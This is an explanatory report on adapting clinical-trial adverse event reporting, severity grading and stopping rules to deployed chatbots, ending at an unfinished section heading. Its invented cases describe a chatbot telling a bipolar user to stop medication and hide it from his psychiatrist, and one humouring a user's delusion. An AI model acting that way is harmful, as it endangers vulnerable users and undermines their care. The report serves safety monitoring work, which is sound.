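# Adverse event reporting and stopping rules for deployed conversational AI

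## How medical trials define, report and act on harm

Adverse event reporting means recording harm that people experience while using a product and passing the record to someone who can act on it. Medicine has the most developed form. A company that tests a new drug on people defines beforehand what will count as harm, records every instance, and sends the worst ones to a regulator within days. In many trials, an independent group also reviews the results as they accumulate and advises whether to continue. A stopping rule is a condition, written in advance, that requires a halt or a formal review.

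Conversational AI is software that holds open-ended conversations with people, some of whom are as ill as the participants in a psychiatric trial. The organisation that makes a chatbot available is its operator, whether or not it trained the underlying model. AI law has begun to give operators reporting duties, but these are newer than the procedure for reporting harm in medical trials and take much of their vocabulary from it.

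### Five terms

Two texts define most of that vocabulary. The first is section 312.32 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, whose current wording is in the eCFR's *IND safety reporting*. It covers studies under an investigational new drug application (IND), which a company files with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test an unapproved drug. The second is E2A, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Its US edition is the FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995).

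An **adverse event** is any unwelcome medical occurrence in someone who uses a drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. A trial participant who slips on ice and breaks a wrist has had an adverse event. The definition is deliberately broad because if staff recorded only the harms they already blamed on the drug, the records would not show harms that nobody suspected. For a chatbot, the term covers any harmful change in a person's health or safety during use, whatever the cause.

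Under the regulatory definition, a **serious adverse event** is one that results in death, is life-threatening, requires admission to hospital or a longer stay there, or causes lasting or significant disability or a birth defect. "Life-threatening" means that the person was at risk of death at the time, not that a more severe form of the event might have killed them. Doctors may also class an event as serious if it could lead to one of these outcomes without treatment. Both texts give drug dependency as an example.

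**Severity** is how intense an event was, which is different from whether it was serious. Suppose two trial participants get headaches. The first is in too much pain to stand for six hours but is well the next morning. Her headache was severe but not serious, because it met none of the tests above. The second has a mild headache, but his doctor admits him to hospital overnight as a precaution because he has a history of stroke. His headache was serious, because hospital admission is one of the tests. Seriousness determines who must be told about an event and how quickly. Trials usually record severity as a word or as a grade on a common scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death).

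**Relatedness** is the question of whether the drug contributed to the event. An event becomes a "suspected adverse reaction" when there is a reasonable possibility that it did, but the two texts define this differently. The FDA edition of E2A defines "reasonable possibility" as a relationship that "cannot be ruled out", though it later refers to facts or arguments that suggest a cause. The US rule requires evidence of a causal relationship. Under that rule, a single case is enough if the event is rare and has a known strong link to drugs, as liver injury has. One or a few cases can be enough if the event is uncommon among the people taking the drug, such as a ruptured tendon. For events that the illness itself often produces, the sponsor needs an aggregate analysis showing that they happen more often in people on the drug than in a control group. A suicidal crisis in a depression trial is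 such an event, as is one in a person who talks to a chatbot because he is depressed. This is the main reason why single cases involving chatbots will so often be inconclusive.

**Expectedness** depends on the investigator's brochure, which summarises what a trial drug's makers know about it. A reaction is unexpected if the brochure does not list it at the severity or level of detail observed. Under the eCFR text, even a reaction known from similar drugs is unexpected until the brochure lists it for the drug being tested. "Expected" therefore means "already documented" and does not imply that the harm is acceptable. If a chatbot's operator has never listed the harms it foresees, every serious event the chatbot might have caused is unexpected.

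### One report, from the ward to the regulator

In a hypothetical trial, the brochure lists no harm worse than raised liver enzymes, which show up in a blood test. On 1 March the investigator, the doctor who leads the trial at one hospital, learns that a participant is in intensive care with liver necrosis (the death of liver tissue) and may not survive.

The investigator's first duty is to tell the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. The international standard for running trials is an ICH guideline, most recently consolidated in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Under it, investigators should report serious events to the sponsor immediately and include their own view of the cause. US law imposes the same duty, whether or not the event seems related to the drug, according to a summary of the rules by WCG, a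 clinical research company. A protocol can exempt some events in advance, such as deaths in a trial that uses death as its outcome measure.

The sponsor finds the reaction unexpected because necrosis is more severe than the raised enzymes listed in the brochure. The reaction is also life-threatening, and a single case of liver injury is enough evidence to suspect the drug. The sponsor must therefore notify the FDA by 8 March. If it decided on 1 March that the case qualified, it must also send a safety report to the FDA and to every investigator using the drug by 16 March. The report must identify any earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them.

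| What the sponsor has learned | eCFR text of the US rule | FDA edition of ICH E2A |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 7 calendar days from first receipt of the information | 7 calendar days from first knowledge that the case qualifies, then a fuller report within 8 more |
| Any other serious, unexpected suspected reaction | 15 calendar days from the sponsor's determination that it qualifies | 15 calendar days from first knowledge that the case meets the minimum criteria |
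| A clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction | 15 calendar days from the same determination | Rapid communication, with no fixed number of days |

When a deadline starts matters as much as how many days it allows. Under the US rule, the 15 days start when the sponsor decides that a case qualifies, so a slow reviewer could in principle delay the deadline. Sponsors must also review all safety information promptly, which guards against this, and a summary on the FDA website counts the 15 days from first receipt. An operator that copied the 15 days without the duty of prompt review could delay its own deadline.

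Under E2A, a sponsor's first report needs only an identifiable patient, a suspect product, an identifiable source, and an event that looks serious, unexpected and plausibly related to the product. Sponsors do not wait for autopsy results or hospital notes, which can follow later. Under the US rule, a sponsor that files a report need not admit, and may deny, that the drug caused or contributed to the event. Without that protection, a company facing lawsuits would have a strong reason to report late or to argue that a case did not qualify.

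The report also goes to the ethics committee, the independent body that approved the trial and can withdraw its approval. The European Medicines Agency text makes the manner of reporting depend on how urgent the case is, and notes that in some regions periodic lists with an overall assessment may be enough. In the United States, where the committee is an institutional review board (IRB), NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* requires researchers to submit every IND safety report. The NIH document relies on guidance for investigators that the FDA issued on 15 December 2025.

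### The monitoring board

Individual reports are good for spotting unusual events but often miss an increase in events that would also occur without the treatment. To detect such increases, many trials have an independent monitoring board (also called a data monitoring committee or a data and safety monitoring board) that reviews the data as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

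Suppose 300 people with severe depression join a trial, 150 on the drug and 150 on a placebo, and 30 of them are admitted to hospital while it runs. The illness alone might account for about that many admissions. But the trial's monitoring board sees the figures for each group, and it would have cause for alarm if 24 of those patients were on the drug and 6 on the placebo, rather than 15 on each.

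The sponsor's trial staff normally do not see results split by treatment group. If they knew which group was doing worse, they might watch it more closely or steer frail patients away from it, and the comparison would then partly measure their behaviour. The sponsor also has money at stake in the result. Under the European Medicines Agency text, staff who run the trial and deal with its hospitals therefore do not receive this information unless the design justifies an exception. When a single reaction is reportable, E2A recommends that the sponsor find out what that patient, and only that patient, was taking, since otherwise it would send regulators many reports about patients on placebo.

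The international guideline requires the board to have relevant expertise, managed conflicts of interest, written procedures and a record of its decisions. In practice, a charter names the members and sets how often they meet, who sees which data and who receives the board's recommendation. It may also state what result would prompt a stop, often as a statistical boundary that the difference between groups must cross. In *Decisions About Early Termination*, Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues advise boards and sponsors to discuss these thresholds with each other before the study begins. They list three grounds for stopping early: the trial can no longer answer its question, the treatment has already proved better, or its harms clearly outweigh its potential benefits.

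In AVATAR therapy, a person who hears distressing voices talks with an animated figure that looks and sounds like the voice. The figure is close to a chatbot, except that a human therapist provides its replies. *Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a trial with 345 participants. Its serious events include suicide attempts, self-harm, hospital admissions and violent incidents that involve the police. The chair of the monitoring board judges whether each serious event was related to the therapy, the software or the research interviews, and user error and deliberate misuse can count as related to the software. The chief investigator and the trial statistician attend parts of the board's meetings but leave before it discusses results by group. The protocol plans no interim analyses but lets the board consider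 whether any are warranted, so having a board does not mean that a trial has a numerical stopping rule.

Boards usually recommend rather than order, because the sponsor is responsible for the product's safety, holds information from other trials and animal studies that the board may not have, and has to carry out any stop, including care for the people who were taking the drug. A sponsor could ignore the advice, but it has force because ethics committees and regulators can also act. An ethics committee can suspend its approval, and E2A explains the seven-day deadline by the chance that such a report will lead regulators to suspend or limit the whole programme. A chatbot operator can appoint a monitoring board, but it cannot create those outside powers itself.

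### After a product goes on sale

After approval, no investigator sees the patient every few weeks. Instead, doctors, patients and relatives report what they happen to notice, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. ICH's *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2025) is the current international guideline for handling these individual reports. In the United States they go to systems such as MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, and VAERS, the database for reactions after vaccination. For devices, part 803 of Title 21 generally gives US manufacturers 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again.

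Adverse event reporting systems miss many events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommends adverse event reporting for AI, cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with some vaccine reactions. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the number of events. In this respect, a deployed chatbot is more like a drug on the market than a drug in a trial, but the marketed drug went through trials first and came with a list of known harms.

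### What a deployed chatbot lacks

The first safeguard that chatbots lack is enrolment. Before anyone joins a trial, staff check who the person is, explain the foreseeable risks and obtain a signature. They must later tell participants about any new information that might change their minds about taking part. Staff also exclude some people, and Garety and colleagues exclude anyone in an acute mental health crisis and anyone unable to consent. Those people can use a chatbot at any hour, and accepting its terms of service does not replace any of these steps.

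The operator also knows almost nothing about a user's health on the first day. Trial staff measure symptoms at the start so that they can later tell a decline from a long-standing condition. When a chatbot user mentions hopelessness in the fifth week, the operator cannot tell whether the feeling began before or after the first conversation.

Follow-up is even harder for chatbot operators. In the AVATAR trial, researchers interview participants at 16 and 28 weeks, ask each time about specific harms, and check everyone's medical notes at the end for events that nobody mentioned. When a chatbot user stops writing, the operator can't tell from its logs whether the person has recovered, lost interest or died. Pragmatic trials, which test treatments within ordinary health care, have a milder version of this problem. *Monitoring for Serious Adverse Events*, by Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, notes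 that harm data in these trials often come late, from health records, and that groups with more staff contact may simply report more harms. Heavy chatbot users could similarly look less safe than light users because they disclose more. The paper also describes a study that added a few lines of background statistics to spine scan reports. The study team worried that the lines might lead doctors to overlook rare, dangerous causes of back pain, so it had outside safety officers track emergency visits within 90 days and deaths within six months. An operator could likewise name the feared harm in advance and look for it in a source outside the product, if it had lawful access to one.

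Operators' randomised experiments also lack a comparison group with no chatbot. They give one version of a feature to some users and another version to the rest, so they can show that one version is worse but not how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

Finally, a deployed conversational AI can change quickly. Under the European Medicines Agency text, a sponsor that significantly reformulates a drug should have results from any further studies needed before participants receive the new version. An AI's operator may replace the model, rewrite its instructions or lengthen its memory in an afternoon, so six months of safety data may cover several different products. Even without such changes, each conversation differs from the last.

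An operator that keeps its logs can read every word its chatbot produced, which gives it a written record of the exposure itself. Drug trials lack this advantage, since a sponsor rarely knows whether a participant took the tablet on a given day.

### Vulnerable users and an invented chatbot

Trial rules and chatbot safety use the word "vulnerable" differently. The European Medicines Agency glossary applies it mainly to people whose willingness to volunteer may be open to undue influence, such as prisoners, medical students and soldiers, along with minors and people who cannot consent. For a chatbot, the more useful meaning is a person more likely than most to be harmed, such as a minor or someone with suicidal thoughts, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and poor judgment). Soldiers are usually not vulnerable in this sense. People can also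 become vulnerable to harm after they sign up, so asking only at registration would miss much of this vulnerability.

The scale of the problem is easier to see with an invented example, a companion chatbot that is sold for company and conversation, makes no medical claims, and has 2 million weekly users in the United States and the European Union. Users average five text conversations a week, or 10 million in total. The operator licenses the language model from a larger developer and adds its own instructions and a memory of past conversations. It changes one of these about once a month. To sign up, people give an email address and tick a box confirming that they are 18 or over. Some users are younger, and some are in crisis when they join.

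Suppose this chatbot contributes to a serious adverse event in one of every 100,000 users each week. In a trial where 345 participants all use it for 28 weeks, the expected number of such events is about 0.1, so the trial would most likely finish without one. Among 2 million users, the expected number is 20 a week, mixed in with the hospital admissions and deaths that would have happened anyway.

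## Defining and grading an adverse event in a conversation

Talking therapies are a closer precedent for chatbots than drugs are, because they also work through conversation and their potential harms are also mostly psychological. But researchers who test these therapies have often recorded no harm, and those who recorded it have disagreed about what counts. An operator writing its own definition can avoid several of their mistakes.

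### How trials of talking therapies and health apps record harm

*The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* (Duggan, Parry and colleagues, 2014) examined 82 trials funded by the UK's National Institute for Health Research. Fourteen were completed studies of psychological treatments, and none mentioned an adverse event in its final report. Readers cannot tell whether nothing went wrong, staff failed to recognise harm, or staff recorded harm but left it out of the report.

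Part of the gap comes from the trial protocols. Some researchers dismissed the possibility of harm in advance, and one protocol said there was no evidence that cognitive behavioural therapy is harmful. Others copied the list of serious events from drug trials. Among psychological protocols that listed adverse events, 39% included birth defects, while only a few mentioned self-harm or distress.

A trial that taught problem-solving to adults with personality disorder had prompted the review. In 2012, the trial's monitoring board saw more self-harm and suicide attempts among people on the programme than in the comparison group. The steering committee could not rule out that the programme was responsible, so it stopped recruitment. Duggan and colleagues knew of no earlier UK trial of a psychological therapy that had stopped recruiting because of adverse events.

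In an older study, the harm took decades to appear. Researchers gave one group of delinquent boys five years of supportive counselling and compared them with matched boys who received the usual services. Thirty years later, many of the pairs had fared about equally. In the rest, the counselled men had done worse, with more deaths, alcoholism, mental disorder and reoffending. Those who had received the most help fared worst, yet the boys and their parents had said they appreciated the counsellors. An operator should therefore not treat high user ratings as evidence that its chatbot is harmless.

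Trials of digital mental health treatments mention adverse events more often than they report that any occurred. In *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023) found 23 completed trials with a published plan and results. Sixteen mentioned adverse events, and six reported that any had occurred. Six trials referred to seriousness, four to relatedness and two to expectedness. Definitions varied between trials. Five counted fatal or life-threatening events, three used a symptom checklist, and one counted a worsening on its main outcome measure. Some trials reported no adverse events but listed reasons for participants dropping out that would have met another trial's definition of an adverse event.

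Other reviews found the same pattern. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024), which covers mental health apps, found adverse event reports in only 55 of 171 trials. In *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a systematic review, seven studies stated that no adverse events occurred, but all seven described something that looked like one, such as new or worsening symptoms. Estimates of how many people experience unwanted effects from psychotherapy range from 3% to over 50%, depending on the definition and the method of assessment, according to *A Risk Ontology for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Virtual Agents* (2025).

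*Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* (Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) sets out a minimum standard for UK researchers on how to define and monitor adverse events, handle unexpected ones, and oversee and report the process. The team developed it through a workshop with 13 people, five of whom had lived experience, and a consultation with 12 respondents.

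Two trial protocols show what a working definition looks like. In the AVATAR trial, Garety and colleagues count an adverse event only if the person needs extra support or input from health professionals. They grade its intensity as mild, moderate or severe according to its impact at the time, and sort serious events separately into three classes:

- Category A covers all deaths.
- Category B covers incidents that acutely endanger someone's health or psychological wellbeing and lead to immediate hospital admission or permanent disability.
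- Category C covers incidents that cause an injury needing immediate medical attention.

Home treatment by a crisis team counts as a serious adverse event, as does violence involving the police, even when the participant is the victim. These categories would suit a chatbot well, but identifying such events depends on the trial's interviews and checks of medical notes.

The second protocol, *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management* (Janbakhsh, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026), does not include that contact. It describes a trial for women who have served in the British armed forces. The app includes an AI chatbot and offers no human support. Participants fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire whose last question screens for suicidal thoughts. Researchers flag an adverse event if the answer to that question rises to 2 ("more than half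 the days") or 3 ("nearly every day"), or if the total score worsens from mild or moderate to severe. Participants must score 0 or 1 on the suicide question to join, so a later 2 or 3 is always an increase.

This rule is clear, takes little work to apply and is hard to reinterpret afterwards. But researchers apply it only at weeks 6 and 10, so it would miss a crisis in week 3 that had passed by week 6, as well as anyone who doesn't return the questionnaire. The protocol also states that the study cannot record serious adverse events, because no mental health or community services are involved. Most chatbot operators also work without these services, so they can't record these events either.

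### Writing the definition

The operator of the invented companion chatbot could start with the broad definition of an adverse event, which is a harmful change in a person's health or safety during use. But staff would need rules for applying that definition.

"During use" needs an end point. If someone last writes to the AI on Monday and attempts suicide on Thursday, the event should count. The operator could count every event from the first conversation until 30 days after the last. The 30-day limit is somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it in advance prevents staff from choosing a convenient limit for each case.

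Operators usually lack the baseline needed to identify a "change." When a new user mentions suicidal thoughts on the first evening, staff should record the event and mark its onset as unknown. If they assumed that every such problem predated the chatbot, they would also discard problems that began after the user started using it but that the user didn't mention for weeks. "A person" should include people who have never used the app, such as a relative whom a user attacks.

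An adverse event is something that happens to a person. The operator also needs to record system failures, which are chatbot actions that breach a written safety standard, whether or not the operator knows of anyone who came to harm. For example, the standard might require the chatbot to respond to a mention of suicide by acknowledging it, asking about the user's immediate safety and giving the details of a crisis line. Without a written standard, reviewers can only give their own opinions on whether a reply was wrong, and those opinions may differ.

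Some system failures are also near misses, meaning that they could have led to serious harm but, as far as the operator knows, did not. Hospital staff can often check that a patient who nearly received the wrong drug is well, but a chatbot operator often cannot check on a user. Some events recorded as near misses will therefore have led to injuries or deaths that nobody reported. Staff should be able to reclassify a near miss if they learn of harm months later.

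A standing condition is continuing harm that affects each of many users slightly and has no single event marking its start or end. Suppose each of a chatbot's 2 million weekly users loses 15 minutes of sleep a week because of late-evening notifications. Together they would lose 500,000 hours of sleep a week, and probably none of them would report it. Because a case file is useless for this kind of harm, the operator would need a survey or an experiment to measure it, a named person responsible for it, and a date for the next review.

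### Why the person and the chatbot need separate grades

Psychotherapy researchers already distinguish bad outcomes from bad practice. *Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression* defines an unwanted event as any negative occurrence during or after treatment, whatever the cause. It defines a side effect as harm from correctly applied treatment, and classes harm from incorrect treatment as malpractice or unethical behaviour. Treating misconduct as a side effect can excuse it. *Construct validity of the Experiences of Therapy Questionnaire (ETQ)* reports that correspondents objected to describing a therapist's sexual exploitation of a patient as a "side-effect".

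A chatbot operator that graded only outcomes would give no grade to a reply that encouraged suicide if the user survived unharmed or stopped writing. If the operator graded only conduct, it would not record a death that followed a conversation meeting its standard, so it could never discover that the standard was wrong.

A system can also cause harm when it works as intended. Gómez Bergin and colleagues describe a trial in which an automated check excluded people with more severe depression, which contributed to feelings of "disappointment, frustration and a sense of exclusion". A chatbot that interrupts a conversation as its rules require might leave a user feeling the same way.

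A reviewer cannot reliably work out the user's outcome from the conversation. Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue in *JMIR Mental Health* that similar language can reflect very different states of mind, and that the link between the symptoms people express and the harm that follows is not simple. They want researchers to collect evidence about users after the conversation, including changes in their sleep, behaviour and openness to counterevidence.

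### Grading what happened to the person

Cancer researchers have used a shared grading scale since 1982, according to the National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting*. The current edition is the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). Its general guideline has five grades:

1. Mild, with few or no symptoms and no need for treatment.
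2. Moderate, with limits on activities such as shopping or managing money.
3. Severe but not immediately life-threatening. The person may need hospital care or be unable to wash or dress without help.
4. Life-threatening, with a need for urgent treatment.
5. Death related to the event.

An event needs to meet only one of a grade's conditions. The criteria adapt the guideline to hundreds of specific problems. For suicidal thoughts, for example, grade 1 is an increase in thoughts of death without a wish to die, and grade 4 is a specific plan with serious intent that requires hospital admission.

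The psychiatric section covers suicidality, delusions and mania, but it needs changes before a chatbot operator can use it. It has no entry for dependence, and it includes harm to others only as threats within grade 4 of conditions such as psychosis. It also has no grade for a suicide attempt with intent to die that does not require hospital admission, because grade 3 covers attempts without intent and grade 4 covers attempts with intent that require admission. The version below fills these gaps and relies less on judgments about hospital care, which an operator's staff are rarely qualified to make.

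| Severity grade | Suicidality | Delusion or mania | Dependence on the chatbot | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More thoughts of death, but no wish to die | Odd beliefs that the person can still doubt, or raised mood with less need for sleep | Distress when the chatbot is unavailable, with no effect on daily life | Repeated thoughts of hurting someone, with no wish to act |
| 2 | Suicidal thoughts without a plan or intent | A false belief that survives clear evidence, or mania that disrupts work or relationships | Use that displaces sleep, work or friendships, or failed attempts to cut down | A wish to hurt a particular person, without a plan |
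| 3 | A plan without serious intent, or self-harm without intent to die | Major losses from acting on the belief or mood, or an inability to manage daily life | Neglect of food, hygiene or medical care, or withdrawal from nearly all human contact | A threat, a plan without serious intent, or an assault that causes minor injury |
| 4 | A plan with serious intent, or any attempt with intent to die | Danger to life, threats of harm, or a need for hospital admission | Self-neglect that endangers life | A plan with serious intent, or an assault that causes serious injury |
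| 5 | Death by suicide | Death resulting from the episode | Death from self-neglect | Death of another person |

Staff should grade an event by the worst point it reached. If the event fits more than one column, they should record each grade and use the highest for the whole case. They also need to record 0 if someone followed up and found no harm, and "unknown" if nobody could follow up. Without the "unknown" code, staff would end up counting users they couldn't reach as unharmed.

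The dependence column has a precedent in talking therapies. *Mostly harmless?* reports from clinical experience that adverse effects are more likely when patients become too dependent on a therapist and lose the ability to solve problems for themselves. This column is the least certain of the four, because it has no established entry to build on and heavy use is not harmful in itself. A housebound person who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day may be better off, so the grades depend on what the use displaces.

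Seriousness is separate from severity, as in drug trials, so even grade 2 suicidal thoughts are a serious adverse event if they lead to a hospital admission.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler classification. Five psychologists labelled conversations between chatbots and simulated patients as safe, self-harm or harm to others. The labels refer to current risk because they are meant to determine whether the chatbot should respond differently in its next message. Because the patients were simulated, there was no later outcome to grade.

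The labels used by Areias and colleagues are enough to trigger an alarm but not detailed enough for a safety record. They did not evaluate severity or separate self-injury from suicidal intent, and they have no category for psychosis, mania or dependence. A user with a growing delusion who threatened nobody would probably count as safe. The "harm to others" label also covers signs that a child or dependent adult is being abused, so it can apply to a user who threatens someone or to a user who is the victim.

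The simpler labels do have an advantage in reliability. The psychologists' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual messages. Reviewers who had to choose among four columns and five grades would probably agree less often. Before relying on the longer scale, an operator should have several clinicians grade the same sample independently, publish their level of agreement, and merge any grades the clinicians cannot tell apart.

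### Grading what the chatbot did

The conduct grade compares the chatbot's replies with the written standard.

| Conduct grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met the standard | Took every required step after a user mentioned suicide |
| 1 | Breached the standard in a way unlikely to affect safety | Left out a required reminder that it is an AI system |
| 2 | Missed, dismissed or dropped a clear sign of danger | Changed the subject after a user described a plan to hurt someone |
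| 3 | Encouraged something dangerous or made help less likely | Advised a user to hide symptoms from a doctor |

Grades 1 to 3 are system failures. A grade 2 or 3 is also a near miss unless the operator knows that a serious adverse event followed. Areias and colleagues likewise rate the chatbot's replies separately from the user's risk, but their rubric covers only how well a reply matched that risk.

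The person who grades the conduct should not know the outcome, because a reviewer who knows that a user died tends to find warning signs in a conversation that would otherwise seem ordinary. Gómez Bergin and colleagues suggest using a blinded committee to check for bias in judgments of relatedness, and blinding makes sense here too. Neither grade shows whether the chatbot contributed to the event. That requires a causality assessment with its own scale.

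### Four invented cases

A woman tells the chatbot that she has been thinking about suicide. It acknowledges this, asks whether she is safe, gives her the details of a crisis line and encourages her to contact her sister. She says she will. Eleven days later, her brother writes to tell the operator that she has died by suicide. The severity grade is 5, the event is serious, and the conduct grade is 0. The system did not fail, but the death still belongs in the record. Several such cases would give the operator reason to ask whether the standard itself was inadequate.

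A man with bipolar disorder says he feels well and asks whether he still needs his medication. The chatbot congratulates him, suggests that he stop taking it and advises him not to tell his psychiatrist. He closes his account that evening. The conduct grade is 3 and the severity grade is unknown, so this is a near miss. It deserves a prompt investigation, because the chatbot could give the same answer to other users the next day.

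A student becomes convinced that radio broadcasts contain messages meant for her. Over five nights she discusses them with the chatbot, which treats the subject as a puzzle and never responds to her remarks that she has stopped sleeping. Her flatmate takes her to hospital, where doctors admit her. The delusion has a severity grade of 4, and the admission makes the event serious. The conduct grade is 2, because the chatbot missed clear signs of danger. A reviewer might argue for a 3, saying that playing along encouraged the belief. The operator should settle such borderline cases in writing so that later reviewers grade them the same way.

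A retired man talks to the chatbot for six hours a day. He has given up his weekly card game and often stays up until 3 a.m., though he eats properly and says he is happier than he has been for years. The severity grade is 2 for dependence, and the event is not serious. The conduct grade is 0 because the operator's standard does not cover length of use. If a survey found milder versions of this pattern in thousands of users, the operator would also have a standing condition to record.

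### Does this turn ordinary distress into a medical event?

People tell a companion chatbot about breakups, bereavements and bad days at work. An operator that filed each of these conversations as an adverse event would be treating ordinary unhappiness as illness. The operator might then train the chatbot to avoid sad topics, making it worse company for people with good reason to be sad.

*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* reports that some researchers consider short-term deterioration a normal part of mental health treatment, while others point out that adverse events tend to go with poorer results. The review recommends that researchers who expect some deterioration say so beforehand and set a numerical threshold above which it counts as an adverse event. Duggan and colleagues count deterioration as an adverse event only if it is sustained, because temporary discomfort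 is often necessary for psychological change.

The defence that people get worse before they get better is weaker for a companion chatbot than for therapy. A therapist who brings up a painful memory has a plan for what comes next and will see the patient again the following week. The chatbot has no treatment plan, so its operator has little reason to assume that a user's decline is a step towards recovery.

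The objection is still a good reason to keep the definition narrow. Grief, loneliness and anger do not appear in the severity table, and an operator tracking low mood could count only declines that last for some weeks. It should not impose a waiting period on suicidality or mania, because a single night of either can be dangerous. The operator could count grade 1 events in its totals without opening a case file or contacting the user, and report only serious events outside the company. Users would still lose privacy, because even counting events requires the operator to search through intimate conversations.

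### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Since 2025, news reports have used the term "AI psychosis" for cases where people develop delusions or other psychotic symptoms after heavy chatbot use. Researchers disagree about whether it describes anything new.

One side argues that chatbots can feed delusions. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes a preprint that attributes delusional thinking in a small number of users to the design of these systems and predicts more cases as use grows. Sapatkin adds that the number of cases so far seems small, but that nobody really knows it. Much of the evidence comes from journalism, and researchers have begun to review it in papers such as *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026). News reports can draw attention to possible cases, but they don't show how common such cases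 are, because journalists select the most striking ones.

The psychiatrist John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Harvard-affiliated hospital in Boston, is more sceptical. He told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of patients but it never came (Boles, 2026, *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*). *Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint, argues that the label "AI psychosis" is too narrow and implies a causal link that the evidence does not support. It proposes a wider category that includes emotional dependence and social withdrawal, and would classify each case by symptom type, presumed mechanism, severity, user vulnerability and system features.

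Torous's experience is good evidence against an epidemic but weak evidence against rare cases. At the rate assumed earlier, the invented chatbot would contribute to about 1,000 serious adverse events of all kinds in a year. Those events would be spread across the United States and the European Union, so any particular clinic could easily see none.

Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* summarises a scheme by Flathers, Roux and Torous that sorts cases by the chatbot's role in the episode, for example as a catalyst. Lehrer suggests that the most relevant existing diagnosis is delusional disorder, in which a person has one or more delusions for at least a month without other prominent psychotic symptoms.

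An operator can keep good records without settling the dispute. Staff should record the symptom, its severity grade and the person's use of the chatbot, but not the label "AI psychosis". The label would prejudge the cause, and staff might not think to apply it to mania. The HMP Global Learning Network reported that a speaker at a psychiatry conference in June 2026 gave clinicians similar advice. The speaker recommended that they document patients' exposure to AI, the themes of the conversations and how symptoms changed, and treat the underlying condition with established methods. If operators and clinicians recorded the same details, investigators could compare a hospital's account of an episode with the conversations that preceded it, provided they had lawful access to both.

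## Detecting events among millions of conversations

An operator can grade only the events it learns about. It may learn of them from user complaints, reports from families and clinicians, news coverage, court cases, or software that scans conversations. The software works within seconds but covers only what people type. The other sources can reveal a hospital admission or a death, though often months late and in a small share of cases.

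### What classifiers look for

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "possible crisis" and "no crisis". *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Grow Therapy, a US company whose coaching chatbot supports patients between therapy sessions. While one language model writes a reply to each message, another checks the message for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, partner violence and medical emergencies. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the patient's therapist. A companion chatbot has no therapist to notify, but its operator could use the same kind of classifier.

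An operator needs to check the chatbot's replies as well as users' messages. The invented man with bipolar disorder told the chatbot that he felt well, so a classifier that read only his messages might find nothing. The danger was in the reply, which advised him to stop his medication. To catch it, the operator would need a second classifier for the chatbot's conduct. The woman whose brother wrote to the operator had mentioned suicide, which would probably have raised a flag, but neither classifier would have detected her death eleven days later.

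Classifiers also find only what their makers decided to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

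### How common the signs are

The most widely quoted estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. They cover three kinds of sign.

| Category | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15%, with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05%, with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent |
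| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%, with possible signs of an emergency | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15%, with potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% |

The two 0.15% figures describe different groups and match only by coincidence. Adding up the user column would count some people twice, because the categories overlap. The two suicide figures are also defined differently, since only the message figure includes implicit signs.

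OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent were still 0.15%, that would be at least 1.35 million people a week.

These figures tend to change meaning as people repeat them. In *ChatGPT*, the German news outlet heise online changed 0.15% of users to 0.15% of conversations. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) apply the figure to all the main chatbots in the United States, and to everyone who seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a wider group than people who show explicit signs of planning or intent. They had few alternatives, because as of May 2026 Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. OpenAI has since published its first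 report on teenagers' use, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

OpenAI calls its numbers an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. A rise in a later year could therefore reflect more users in crisis or only better detection.

### Why most alarms are false

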